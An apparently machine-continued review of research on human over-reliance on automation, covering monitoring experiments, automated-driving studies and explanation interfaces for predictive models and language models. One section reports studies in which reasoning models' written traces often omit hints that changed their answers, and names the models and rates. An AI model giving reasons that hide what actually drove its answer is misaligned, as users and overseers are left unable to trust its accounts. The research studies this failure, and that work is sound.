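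When the routine's reliability varied, people soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. When its reliability stayed constant, people caught far fewer, and the gap grew over two hours. Both groups had been equally good at spotting faults by hand. In the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the routine off, and the constant group improved but still did not catch up. Both groups did the other tasks equally well, so neglect of those tasks does not explain the difference. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh also found that people who had only the meters to watch detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied, so the problem seems to occur only when people have other tasks to do at the same time.

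When reliability was constant, its level made no significant difference. People whose routine missed 7 faults in every block were no better at catching them than people whose routine missed 2. This is hard to reconcile with the cost-of-checking account of reliance, on which a higher chance of error should make people check more. But only a handful of people saw each constant level, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The 1992 report draws on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who meet a device repeatedly under the same conditions form a view of it early and stop revising it. On this idea, people would keep revising their view if reliability varied.

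The researchers measured how well participants detected faults and did not measure trust directly. They call the failure to detect faults "complacency", but participants may have watched the meters less because they judged that the other two tasks deserved their attention, and the researchers had told them to focus on those tasks. Even so, the varying group caught most of the faults without letting their performance on the other two tasks slip.

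### Driving

Ordinary people are in the same position as these operators when they supervise a car that drives itself. In 2019 psychologists at Ulm University published two driving-simulator experiments. In the first, 31 participants played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove itself along a motorway and overtook other vehicles seven times. After each overtaking, they rated their trust from 1 to 7.

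Half of the participants saw the car malfunction, slow down and stop at the side of the road. Among those who did not, trust rose from 4.9 to 5.7 over the drive. Both groups had to take the wheel once when the car reached its limits, and trust dipped slightly before recovering. In the group that saw the malfunction, trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1 afterward, but it was back at 5.7 after the next overtaking and ended no lower than in the other group. A second request to take over, near the end, lowered trust in both groups, and it had not recovered by the last rating. That rating came after only one more stretch of automated driving, so the longer-term effect is unclear.

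The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether advance information protects trust. Some participants learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and they experienced a malfunction during practice. The others learned only that the car would go into a safe mode if something went wrong. The information did not lower trust at the start. When the malfunction came, trust fell from 5.6 to 5.1 among uninformed drivers but only from 5.8 to 5.7 among informed ones. Those groups had only 11 and 12 people, and the researchers tested each group for a dip instead of testing whether the dips differed. The result is unsurprising, since the informed drivers had learned nothing new from the malfunction, but a larger study might find a smaller effect.

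It is reasonable for a driver to trust a car more as a drive goes smoothly, but a few successes are weak evidence about rare failures. A car that failed on one in 20 overtaking manoeuvres would still complete seven in a row about 70% of the time. Even a car that failed on one in three would do so about 6% of the time. To be reasonably sure that a car fails less than once in 1,000 hours, a driver would need to see about 3,000 hours without a failure. No driver can see that many in her first weeks with a car, so she has to rely on other people's testing or guess.

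Victor and colleagues measured behaviour rather than ratings in a test-track study at Volvo, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). In three experiments, 106 drivers supervised a car that drove itself very reliably. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to act. Ljung Aust's Volvo Cars presentation, *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (2020), reports that 21 of 76 of these drivers (28%) crashed. They were looking at the object when they hit it.

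Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility, but neither measure prevented the crashes. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers who crashed had not understood that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with the obstacle. The second officer of the Royal Majesty similarly failed to act on his lookouts' reports. A system that checks whether drivers are looking at the road would not have detected the problem.

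Advance information seemed to help in Ulm but did not prevent crashes at Volvo. Part of the reason may be that the Ulm drivers had experienced a malfunction in practice, whereas the Volvo instructions only described the limits in words. The studies also measured different things. Informed drivers in Ulm kept a steady level of trust, but the simulated car brought itself to a safe stop, so they never had to show that they would recognize a failure in time. The Volvo result is stronger evidence about over-reliance, but it comes from a single staged event, so the 28% is not an estimate of how often drivers crash in traffic.

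### From students to professional operators

Jieun Lee paid students 2,460 yen per session of about three hours, and the Ulm participants got 8 or 10 euros or course credit. In Ulm, a crash would have set the Tetris score to zero and taken away the driver's chance at a prize. People in these conditions have little reason to worry about a system's mistakes. Jieun Lee contrasts the students, who knew that nothing could go wrong, with professional rail operators in another study, for whom predictability was an important part of trust. Rail operators can't ignore small errors. Students may tolerate faults that would make a professional take over, or they may abandon a good system because they lose little without its help.

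Failures also happen much more often in the laboratory than in real use. The automatic routine in the complacency experiments missed at least two faults every ten minutes, because a researcher with two hours per participant needs many failures to get enough data. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could hurt performance after a total failure even if the system had been 99% reliable or better. That is plausible, and the Volvo crashes, which came after half an hour of faultless driving, support it, but the experiment never tested reliability above 87.5%.

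The experimenters either chose at random who saw which fault or showed every participant all of them, so they could tell what caused differences in trust, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory. The results are therefore good evidence that in professionals, too, trust can lag behind changes in a system, self-confidence can affect whether people use it, and steady reliability can dull attention, but they are poor evidence of how strong these effects are after years on the job. Professionals have seen far more of the system and have usually been trained in how it fails, which should make their trust better calibrated. They have also sat through many more uneventful hours, which can dull their attention. An experiment of a few hours can't show which matters more. Finding out requires following the same people for years, as researchers did with fighter pilots.

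## Experiments on explaining a model's predictions

The operators and drivers in those simulators learned what a system could do by watching it work. A predictive model, which sorts cases into categories or estimates a number, can also show users information with each answer, such as highlighted words, the weight of each factor or a confidence score. Researchers have run many experiments to test whether people then follow the model when they should. Most participants were paid online workers who spent between 15 minutes and an hour on the task, though a few experiments used pilots or doctors.

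### What the experiments compare

In the usual design, some people do a task alone, some get the model's answer, and some get the answer with an explanation. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the last two groups.

Early studies often reported that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight such studies, and in all of them the model alone did better than the people it was helping. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, people got 51% right alone and 75% with help, while the model got 87%. When a model is that much better than its users, anything that makes them accept its answers more often will raise their score.

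Suppose an explanation makes people more likely to agree with the model, whether it is right or wrong. They accept 80% of its right answers instead of 70%, and 60% of its wrong answers instead of 50%. On 100 yes-or-no questions, they would score as follows.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model right on 80 questions | 66 | 72 |
| Model right on 50 questions | 60 | 60 |

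When a model is more accurate than the people using it, an explanation can look useful even though it has increased over-reliance and left people no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An experiment therefore has to report separately how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice. It also needs a comparison group that answered the same questions without the model, because people who agree with a wrong answer may have reached it on their own.

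Researchers also measure reliance in different ways. Some count how often the final answer agrees with the model's. Others ask for an answer first and count only how often people switch after disagreeing, which is stricter. For numerical estimates, they often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved towards the model's estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the person's first one. Someone who first prices a flat at $600,000, sees the model's estimate of $1 million and settles on $800,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. None of these measures shows whether people were right to rely on the model.

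### Reasons, highlights and confidence scores

In 2003 Mary Dzindolet and colleagues reported three experiments in which students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it even when it was reliable, much as Dietvorst's participants later did with forecasts. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. The explanation raised trust without matching it to the aid's reliability, because knowing why an aid makes mistakes in general doesn't show which of its answers are wrong.

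A model's confidence score varies from case to case. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. Participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the model's. The researchers picked 40 cases per person so that the model's confidence was very high on some and close to chance on others.

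Without confidence scores, people switched to the model at about the same rate regardless of its confidence. With scores, they switched much more often when the model's confidence was above 80%. The pattern was the same for participants who delegated cases to the model without seeing its answers. The scores helped people match their reliance to the model's confidence, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and participants were worse than the model at every level of confidence, so relying on their own judgement when the score was low did not help.

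Zhang and colleagues also explained each prediction with a chart, in which a bar for each fact showed how far it pushed the prediction towards a high or low income. People who saw the chart trusted confident and unconfident predictions about equally, as did people who were given no extra information. Like a confidence score, the chart could show when the model was unsure, because the bars would nearly cancel out, but participants had to add them up to notice. Only nine people saw the charts, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

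Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,626 people, using questions on which the model and people were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law-school admission questions. They earned a bonus for accuracy and learned after every question whether they had been right. On all three tasks, people who saw the model's answer and its confidence did better than the model alone or people working alone. On beer reviews they scored 89%, compared with 84% for the model and 82% for people working alone.

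Explanations did not raise accuracy further. People were 88% accurate on beer reviews when the words that had most influenced the model were highlighted, and explanations written by one of the researchers did no better than the automatic ones. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the model's answer raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, so people trusted the model more whether or not it was right. Guo and colleagues' re-analysis of the law questions is consistent with this. On book reviews, however, explanations improved people's accuracy by about 5% on the questions the model got wrong. Most people found those questions easy, and Bansal's team suggests that people learned to rely on the model less after seeing it make several obvious mistakes.

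The researchers also tested an explanation that gave reasons for both possible answers when the model's confidence was low, and only for the model's answer when its confidence was high. People then agreed with low-confidence answers less often, but they were no more accurate, because doubting the model only helps people who can then find the right answer. Still, on beer reviews, 70% of people who saw expert-written explanations of this kind called the model's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

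The confidence scores may simply have left little for explanations to add. On each set of 50 reviews, the model was right on 24 of the 25 it was most confident about and on 18 of the other 25. Someone who followed it on the confident half, and relied on her own judgement for the rest, would have scored 89% on beer reviews if she did as well on the unclear ones as people usually did. That is what participants with confidence scores achieved. (The unclear reviews were probably harder for people too, so the match is partly luck.)

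Explanations also do little to raise people's confidence in their own decisions. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people working alone with people who got a model's prediction, with or without an explanation. The prediction made people slightly more confident, and adding an explanation had no further effect.

### Showing people the whole model

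Some researchers have shown people the entire model instead of explaining individual predictions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions. The model used either two or eight factors. Some people saw it as a black box, and others saw the weight it gave each factor, such as $350,000 per bathroom.

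People who saw the weights of the two-factor model were the best at guessing its predictions, which supports the argument that an interpretable model lets users foresee its behaviour. But they did not follow it any more closely than people with the eight-factor black box followed theirs, although on ordinary apartments everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model. In the first experiment they reported more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but that difference did not reappear when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

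The researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added value for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Surprisingly, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to that price than people who could not, even though the large weight on bathrooms reveals the mistake. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with any version of the model did worse than people without one, and those who saw the weights did worst.

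Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment. Two later experiments support this. In one, participants priced all the apartments before they heard about the model, and those who later saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than people in the earlier experiments had. In the other, a note on the screen pointed out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights nearly disappeared.

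### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before accepting an AI's answer. Their method, called cognitive forcing, comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's first impression. The 199 online participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated model, right 75% of the time, listed the ingredients it recognized and suggested replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrates.

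Some participants saw all of this immediately, in some cases with a warning when the model was unsure. In the forcing designs, people either had to choose first and could then revise their choice, had to click to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No model | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
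| Right, on questions the model got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the model's wrong answer, on the same questions | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right, on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people with no model still did much better on the questions the model got wrong. The score on all questions stayed about the same, since people in the forcing designs did worse on the questions the model got right. Working back from these averages, they chose correctly on roughly 67% of those questions, compared with 72% for people who saw the explanation at once. Their reliance matched the model's correctness somewhat better, mostly because they relied on it less overall.

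On the whole task, which also included choosing the best replacement, forcing lowered agreement with wrong advice from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the improvement on this task came from people who enjoy thinking hard, as measured by a short questionnaire. On questions the model got wrong, these people's share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11%. Other people's share rose from 3% to about 6%, which was not significant.

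Participants who said they trusted the model more did worse on the questions it got wrong. They also gave their least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which is a problem for anyone who wants to sell such a design or hopes staff will keep it switched on.

Whenever the model was wrong, it had failed to recognize the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so that ingredient was missing from the list on the screen. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have caught the mistake, but nearly two thirds of the people who were immediately shown the explanation still chose the model's wrong answer.

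### Explanations that expose a wrong answer

The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are the clearest case in which explanations alone, without forcing, reduced over-reliance. They tested whether people check an answer when checking takes little enough effort. Each maze had four possible exits. The model named one and, in some conditions, drew a path to it. The model was wrong on one maze in five, and any path it drew in those mazes went through a wall.

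The first experiment had 340 participants. On small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the drawn path made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. It didn't help on 25-by-25 mazes either, though the researchers had expected it to. On 50-by-50 mazes, people accepted wrong exits less often when they saw the path. Their overall accuracy also rose, which means they had not simply become more suspicious of everything.

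Later experiments varied how hard it was to check the AI's answer. Some participants got the path as a written list of moves ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze, while others got a drawing that showed everything after the broken wall in a second colour. The easier the explanation was to use, the more it reduced over-reliance. Paying people more for right answers also reduced it.

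The researchers built these explanations so that a wrong answer always came with a visible flaw. Highlighted words don't guarantee this, as in Fok's example of the film review. The maze results show that people will use an easy check when they have one, but not that ordinary models' explanations provide one.

### Telling people about a model's limits

Developers can also describe a model's weaknesses to users before they start, as EU law will require for high-risk systems. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested this in October 2025 with 418 people chosen to represent the UK population. For each of 15 skin lesions, participants saw a model's judgement, a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how familiar that kind of image was to the model, and a map of the areas that had influenced the judgement.

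Before they began, participants saw either no examples of the model's predictions, two confident ones, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A final group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the model's answer even though the lesion was the same. After every lesion, participants rated their trust in the prediction and how accurate they thought it was, and those who estimated accuracy best won a bonus.

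The warning about limits had a small and inconsistent effect. The researchers compared people's ratings with six measures of the model's real performance. People who got the warning differed reliably from people who saw no examples on three of the six comparisons for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. The warning made no clear difference to scores on a general questionnaire about trust in the system once the researchers allowed for how trusting people were to begin with. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident did not matter. Trust did not get closer to the model's real performance over the 15 lesions.

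The set of 15 lesions a person saw seemed to matter much more than what she had learned beforehand. The set accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, and the information for about 3%. The researchers conclude that experience with individual cases matters more than instructions. But much of the difference comes from how they measured the gap. The model's true accuracy differs between sets, so the gap would vary even if everyone gave the same trust rating. The set accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. Participants did not have to make decisions about the lesions, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have changed what they did.

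In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) had 160 participants estimate the calories in photographed meals and decide each time whether to rely on themselves or on an AI agent. The agent's explanations stressed its honesty about what it could do and how sure it was, its openness about how it reached the estimate, or its fairness, which meant pointing out possible biases in its data or algorithm.

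Mehrotra's team counted trust as appropriate when a person's belief about how well the agent would do matched how well it actually did. They put people who chose the party they trusted less in a separate category. Participants reached appropriate trust more often with the explanations about bias, but their reported trust grew more and recovered better with the explanations about honesty. A company that chose a design by reported trust would therefore have picked the one that led to appropriate trust less often.

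### Pilots and clinicians

Professionals know their subject, so they should be better than online workers at spotting a bad explanation. Researchers have tested them less often, and the results are mixed.

In 2016 Garrett Sadler and colleagues published an experiment with 12 airline pilots and a NASA planning tool that recommends where to land aircraft that can't reach their destination. The pilots had to find airports for several aircraft at once, under time pressure. At the lowest level of transparency, the tool showed them the recommended airport and basic facts about weather and runways. The middle level added a risk rating, and the highest level added the reasoning behind that rating.

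As transparency rose, the pilots trusted the tool more, accepted its recommendations more often, and checked them less. They checked more when the options were risky, as one would expect of people who weigh the effort of checking against the harm a mistake could do. The researchers saw the results as evidence that transparency helps pilots rely on the tool. But the experiment varied how risky the options were, not whether the tool was right, so it doesn't show whether checking less was sensible. It was sensible if the reasons on the screen let the pilots confirm a good recommendation at a glance, but dangerous if the reasons merely sounded good.

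In a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without a model's help, they were right 73% of the time. A sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with an explanation that highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used. The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, one of which leaned towards pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them.

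For the biased models, explanations made a difference of about 2 points, which could be due to chance. The highlights for these models marked parts of the image that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, the kind of warning sign Fok and Weld illustrated with their lung-cancer example, but most clinicians did not act on it. They may not have known that a model could be biased in this way, or they may have found the highlights too vague to read as a reason. The highlights did not help clinicians match their trust to the quality of the model, and biased models harmed their decisions more than sound models helped.

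Newer work adapts the explanation to the user's current trust in the system. In two experiments, one with laypeople answering science questions and one with doctors making diagnoses, researchers gave people reasons for the system's answer when their trust was low and reasons against it when their trust was high. This cut inappropriate reliance (over-reliance and under-reliance combined) by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Making people pause before answering also reduced over-reliance. The method uses an effect that was a problem in Bansal's study, where explanations persuaded people whether or not the answer was right. In ordinary use, though, a system would have to estimate how much each user trusts it, and giving reasons against its answer would do harm when a user's high trust was deserved.

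### What separates the successes from the failures

Unlike most other explanations, confidence scores and maze paths tend to look different when the answer is wrong. A path that cuts through a wall can only belong to a wrong exit, and low scores are more common among wrong answers than right ones. By contrast, a model can highlight words for any answer, right or wrong, and a general account of why a system errs is the same on every question.

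But a visible difference doesn't help if people don't look for it. The meal list and the chest X-rays both contained signs of error, and most people missed them. The interventions that worked got people to consider the case itself, either by making them answer before they saw the advice or by telling them that an apartment was odd. These results favour interfaces that point out what to check over ones that show everything about the model. The number of factors on the screen is therefore a poor measure of how much an interface helps.

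Users also need to know something the model doesn't. In Zhang's experiment, trust followed the model's confidence quite well, but accuracy stayed the same because participants had no better prediction to replace a doubtful one. Telling some of them that they knew a fact the model lacked, whether the person was married, made no difference. Such an experiment can show that these users could not have used explanations, but not that explanations are useless. Bansal's null result is more informative because participants did have something to add. They beat the model with the help of its confidence scores, and explanations still made no further improvement.

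On this evidence, a confidence score is the best thing to show first, if it is accurate. Zhang's team checked their model's scores against how often it was right. Bansal's team found that their neural network's scores were poorly calibrated, a common fault, and corrected them before the experiment. Such a correction is based on past cases, so it can fail when a model starts to see a different kind of patient or customer, and the displayed score will look just as precise as before.

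## Experiments on explanations written by language models

In the experiments described so far, the explanation usually came from a researcher or from a separate method for describing a finished model. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes its own explanations. It answers a legal question with a paragraph of reasons, and the prose is just as fluent when the answer is wrong. A paragraph gives the reader more to check than a few highlighted words do. But a system that gets the answer wrong also writes the reasons for it, and those reasons may leave out whatever led to the answer.

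### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues planted cues in questions for language models. Some cues attributed an answer to an expert, and others used an option's position to suggest that it was right. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step reasoning did not mention them, so a reader would have seen only an argument for the answer.

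Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. This written working is called a reasoning trace. In 2025 Chen and colleagues gave two of these models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When a model switched to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether its trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

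Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using hints that always pointed to a wrong option. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it had changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The apparent improvement since 2025 at least partly reflects differences between the tests. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, also scored higher this time, at 74.8%, and Young used more explicit hints and a broader criterion for acknowledging them. Judging the same traces a different way raised the overall rate to 82.6%, so the rates are only useful for comparing models within one study.

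The traces mentioned some kinds of hint much less often than others. The rate was 35.5% for claims that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation, 53.9% for claims that a Stanford professor favoured the option, and 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key. This matters because ordinary users often say what they, or someone they respect, already believe. If that changes the answer, the stated reasons may make it look like an independent conclusion.

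Someone who reads only the final answer learns even less. In a cruder test, Young searched the traces and the answers for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress acknowledgement of the hint, but brevity may account for part of the gap, since a final answer usually leaves out most of the reasoning.

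*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a study of small Llama and Gemma models, argues that the test itself is flawed because written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look harder at one option and find steps that actually produce the answer. A search for hint words can also mislead because a model may repeat a hint that had no influence on its reasoning.

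Unfaithful reasons can still help a reader check a single answer, as with Fok's maze path, if she can spot the mistakes in them.

### Spotting a mistake in the text

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether people can find mistakes in a language model's solutions. They had GPT-5 solve short arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and planted one mistake in some of the solutions. Fifty people, recruited in university classes, looked for mistakes and later chose their favourite format.

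| Format | Chose it as favourite | Located the planted mistake | Saw a mistake in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Filled-in template | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Majority of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |

Plain steps scored best on both measures of checking, although slightly more people preferred a plan followed by a solution. When asked which format made mistakes easiest to locate, 13 of the 50 chose the ordered subproblems, more than chose any other format. However, that was also the format in which people most often saw mistakes that weren't there.

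The differences between formats are less certain than they appear in the table. Each participant checked one problem in each format, so every rate rests on fewer than 50 judgements, and the gap between 7.7% and 19.2% may reflect only a handful of them. For the factual questions, Lim and colleagues planted mistakes in only two of the formats, so the mix of problems differed between formats. A planted mistake in otherwise sound working is probably also easier to find than one that a model has built a whole argument around.

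In the experiment in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which also involved flawed reasoning, people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, rather than on the quality of its reasoning. Those with more trust noticed fewer flaws. Participants were poor at noticing missing steps, perhaps because readers routinely fill in the unstated steps of an argument.

### Visual puzzles and law questions

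Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In their first experiment, 27 people solved up to 16 visual puzzles each. Each puzzle was a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and participants chose the missing panel from several options. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw its explanation, and could change their answer each time. They were paid according to how many puzzles they got right, and they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

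In one block of puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied both the answer and a written explanation. In the other, a neural network called DCNet supplied the answer, and the explanation was a heatmap showing which parts of the image had influenced the answer.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

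Seeing the answer raised accuracy by almost 13 points and left confidence about the same, while seeing the explanation raised confidence by a fifth of a point without improving accuracy. If the AI's 76% record held for these puzzles, people would have gained far more by copying it, so their main problem was under-reliance, which the explanations did not reduce.

In the second experiment, 100 people in five groups each worked on ten hard puzzles, which Cohen and colleagues picked so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. One group had no AI and scored 24.6%. The others saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability of each option. Cohen and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on law-school admission questions with 80 people and ChatGPT-5, in which one group read explanations written by experts instead of seeing a heatmap. The table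 shows how often people accepted the AI's right answers and how often they recovered from its wrong ones, which means rejecting the wrong answer and finding the right one.

| Task and support | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, written explanation (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities (DCNet) | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
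| Law, answer only (ChatGPT-5) | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law, written explanation (ChatGPT-5) | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law, expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Law, probabilities (ChatGPT-5) | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, the gap between 16.2% and 37.5% looks large. Each group of 20 people faced 80 wrong answers, so it amounts to 13 recoveries against 30. But the group with probabilities also turned down ten more of the AI's 120 right answers, so it finished only seven correct answers ahead out of 200. (The 57.0% is worked out from the other two figures in its row.)

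*The Persuasion Paradox*, an earlier version of the paper, concluded that written explanations can make people more confident and more reliant without improving their results, and can sometimes make the results worse. In the August 2026 revision, Cohen and colleagues report that recovery from the models' errors did not differ significantly across the four kinds of support (p = .055). Chance alone would produce differences that large about once in 18 experiments. That is suggestive, but a more serious weakness is that the two groups got answers from different models, and the researchers picked the puzzles for each group separately. People may have recovered more often from DCNet's errors because DCNet failed on puzzles that people find easier.

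A simple rule made better use of DCNet's probabilities than the participants did. The rule takes the network's answer if its top option leads the next by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. It would have scored 69.5% on the same group's responses, compared with the participants' 60.5%. It would have recovered from slightly fewer errors than people did but accepted 95% of the right answers.

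On the law questions, people who read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its errors. They were the only group to score higher than the AI alone, which got 60%. The paper gives identical test statistics for error correction and total score, probably through a copying mistake, so only the difference in total score is clearly significant. Showing people the AI's probabilities didn't help, because ChatGPT-5 usually gave its chosen option a very high probability whether or not it was right.

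Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons suit verbal tasks, whereas someone solving a visual puzzle has to turn sentences back into shapes. That is plausible, but the two tasks also used different models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have explained the puzzles badly. The prompt may also matter, because ChatGPT-5 had instructions to write a sentence or two about each of the four options, which lets a reader compare them. In Bansal's experiment, by contrast, explanations of answers to law questions made people follow the model whether it was right or wrong. Tim Miller proposed in 2023 that systems should give evidence for and against every option instead of recommending one. The law result is consistent with that idea but doesn't test it.

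### Evidence next to the explanation

Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers listed sources, while explanations could increase that reliance. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, point out that Kim's participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, so much of the effect may have come from the mere presence of a credible source. Kim's team had checked that the sources were accurate, but language models in ordinary use sometimes invent references, and a user who never opens them won't find out.

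Warren and colleagues gave 208 online workers eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it. For each claim, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty, and participants could open the two documents behind the verdict on the same screen. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's certainty or doubt, and a third saw only the verdict and percentage. For the windmill claim, the verdict was "false", and the reasons pointed readers to a sentence they could check in one of the documents, about how quickly a well-placed windmill generates the energy used to build it.

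Participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They used it 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. They used wrong verdicts 39% of the time when given reasons for the verdict, 36% when given no reasons, and 32% when given reasons for the model's certainty. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In the group given only documents, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that also had written reasons. Participants read less because they had the written reasons, apparently without making worse decisions.

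Every group could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents reduced over-reliance. The case for evidence is based on what participants opened and on their own reports, in which they named the documents as a basis for 68% of their decisions. The task also encouraged participants to use the AI. In a pilot that asked whether each claim was true, several participants just read the documents and ignored the AI, so Warren and colleagues changed the question and added a five-minute limit.

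The researchers left out the names of the sources, and participants tried to guess how reliable the documents were, often by looking for statistics. Some found a document credible because it had numbers in it, which a misleading document can have too. Participants who trusted the AI less reported using the evidence more, although the experiment doesn't show which caused the other. (The paper's figures on trust and following the AI are hard to interpret, since the correlation is positive overall but negative within every group.)

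### Expressions of doubt

A language model can also put its uncertainty into words. In 2024 Kim and colleagues found that people over-relied less when answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...". Warren and colleagues found a similar response to numerical certainty, with participants using 63% of verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 47% of those below it.

In the fact-checking experiment, though, that response did not help anyone, because the researchers had balanced the eight claims so that the AI was wrong as often when its certainty was high as when it was low. Similarly, if a model hedges right and wrong answers equally, people will reject more of both, so over-reliance will fall but under-reliance will rise.

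An inconsistency in an explanation is more useful because it is tied to a particular mistake. In Kim's 2025 study, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, and one of Warren and colleagues' participants reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading its reasons. A contradiction can reveal an error just as a maze path that runs through a wall does, although nobody designed the contradiction to appear. A wrong answer with a consistent explanation gives no such warning, and newer models that write better could contradict themselves less often while still giving some wrong answers.

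### Expert teams and several advisers

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people who knew their task well and wanted to win. In their trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams, each with two AI teammates at a time. Outside developers had built the 16 AI agents on models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. The questions were deliberately hard for both humans and AI.

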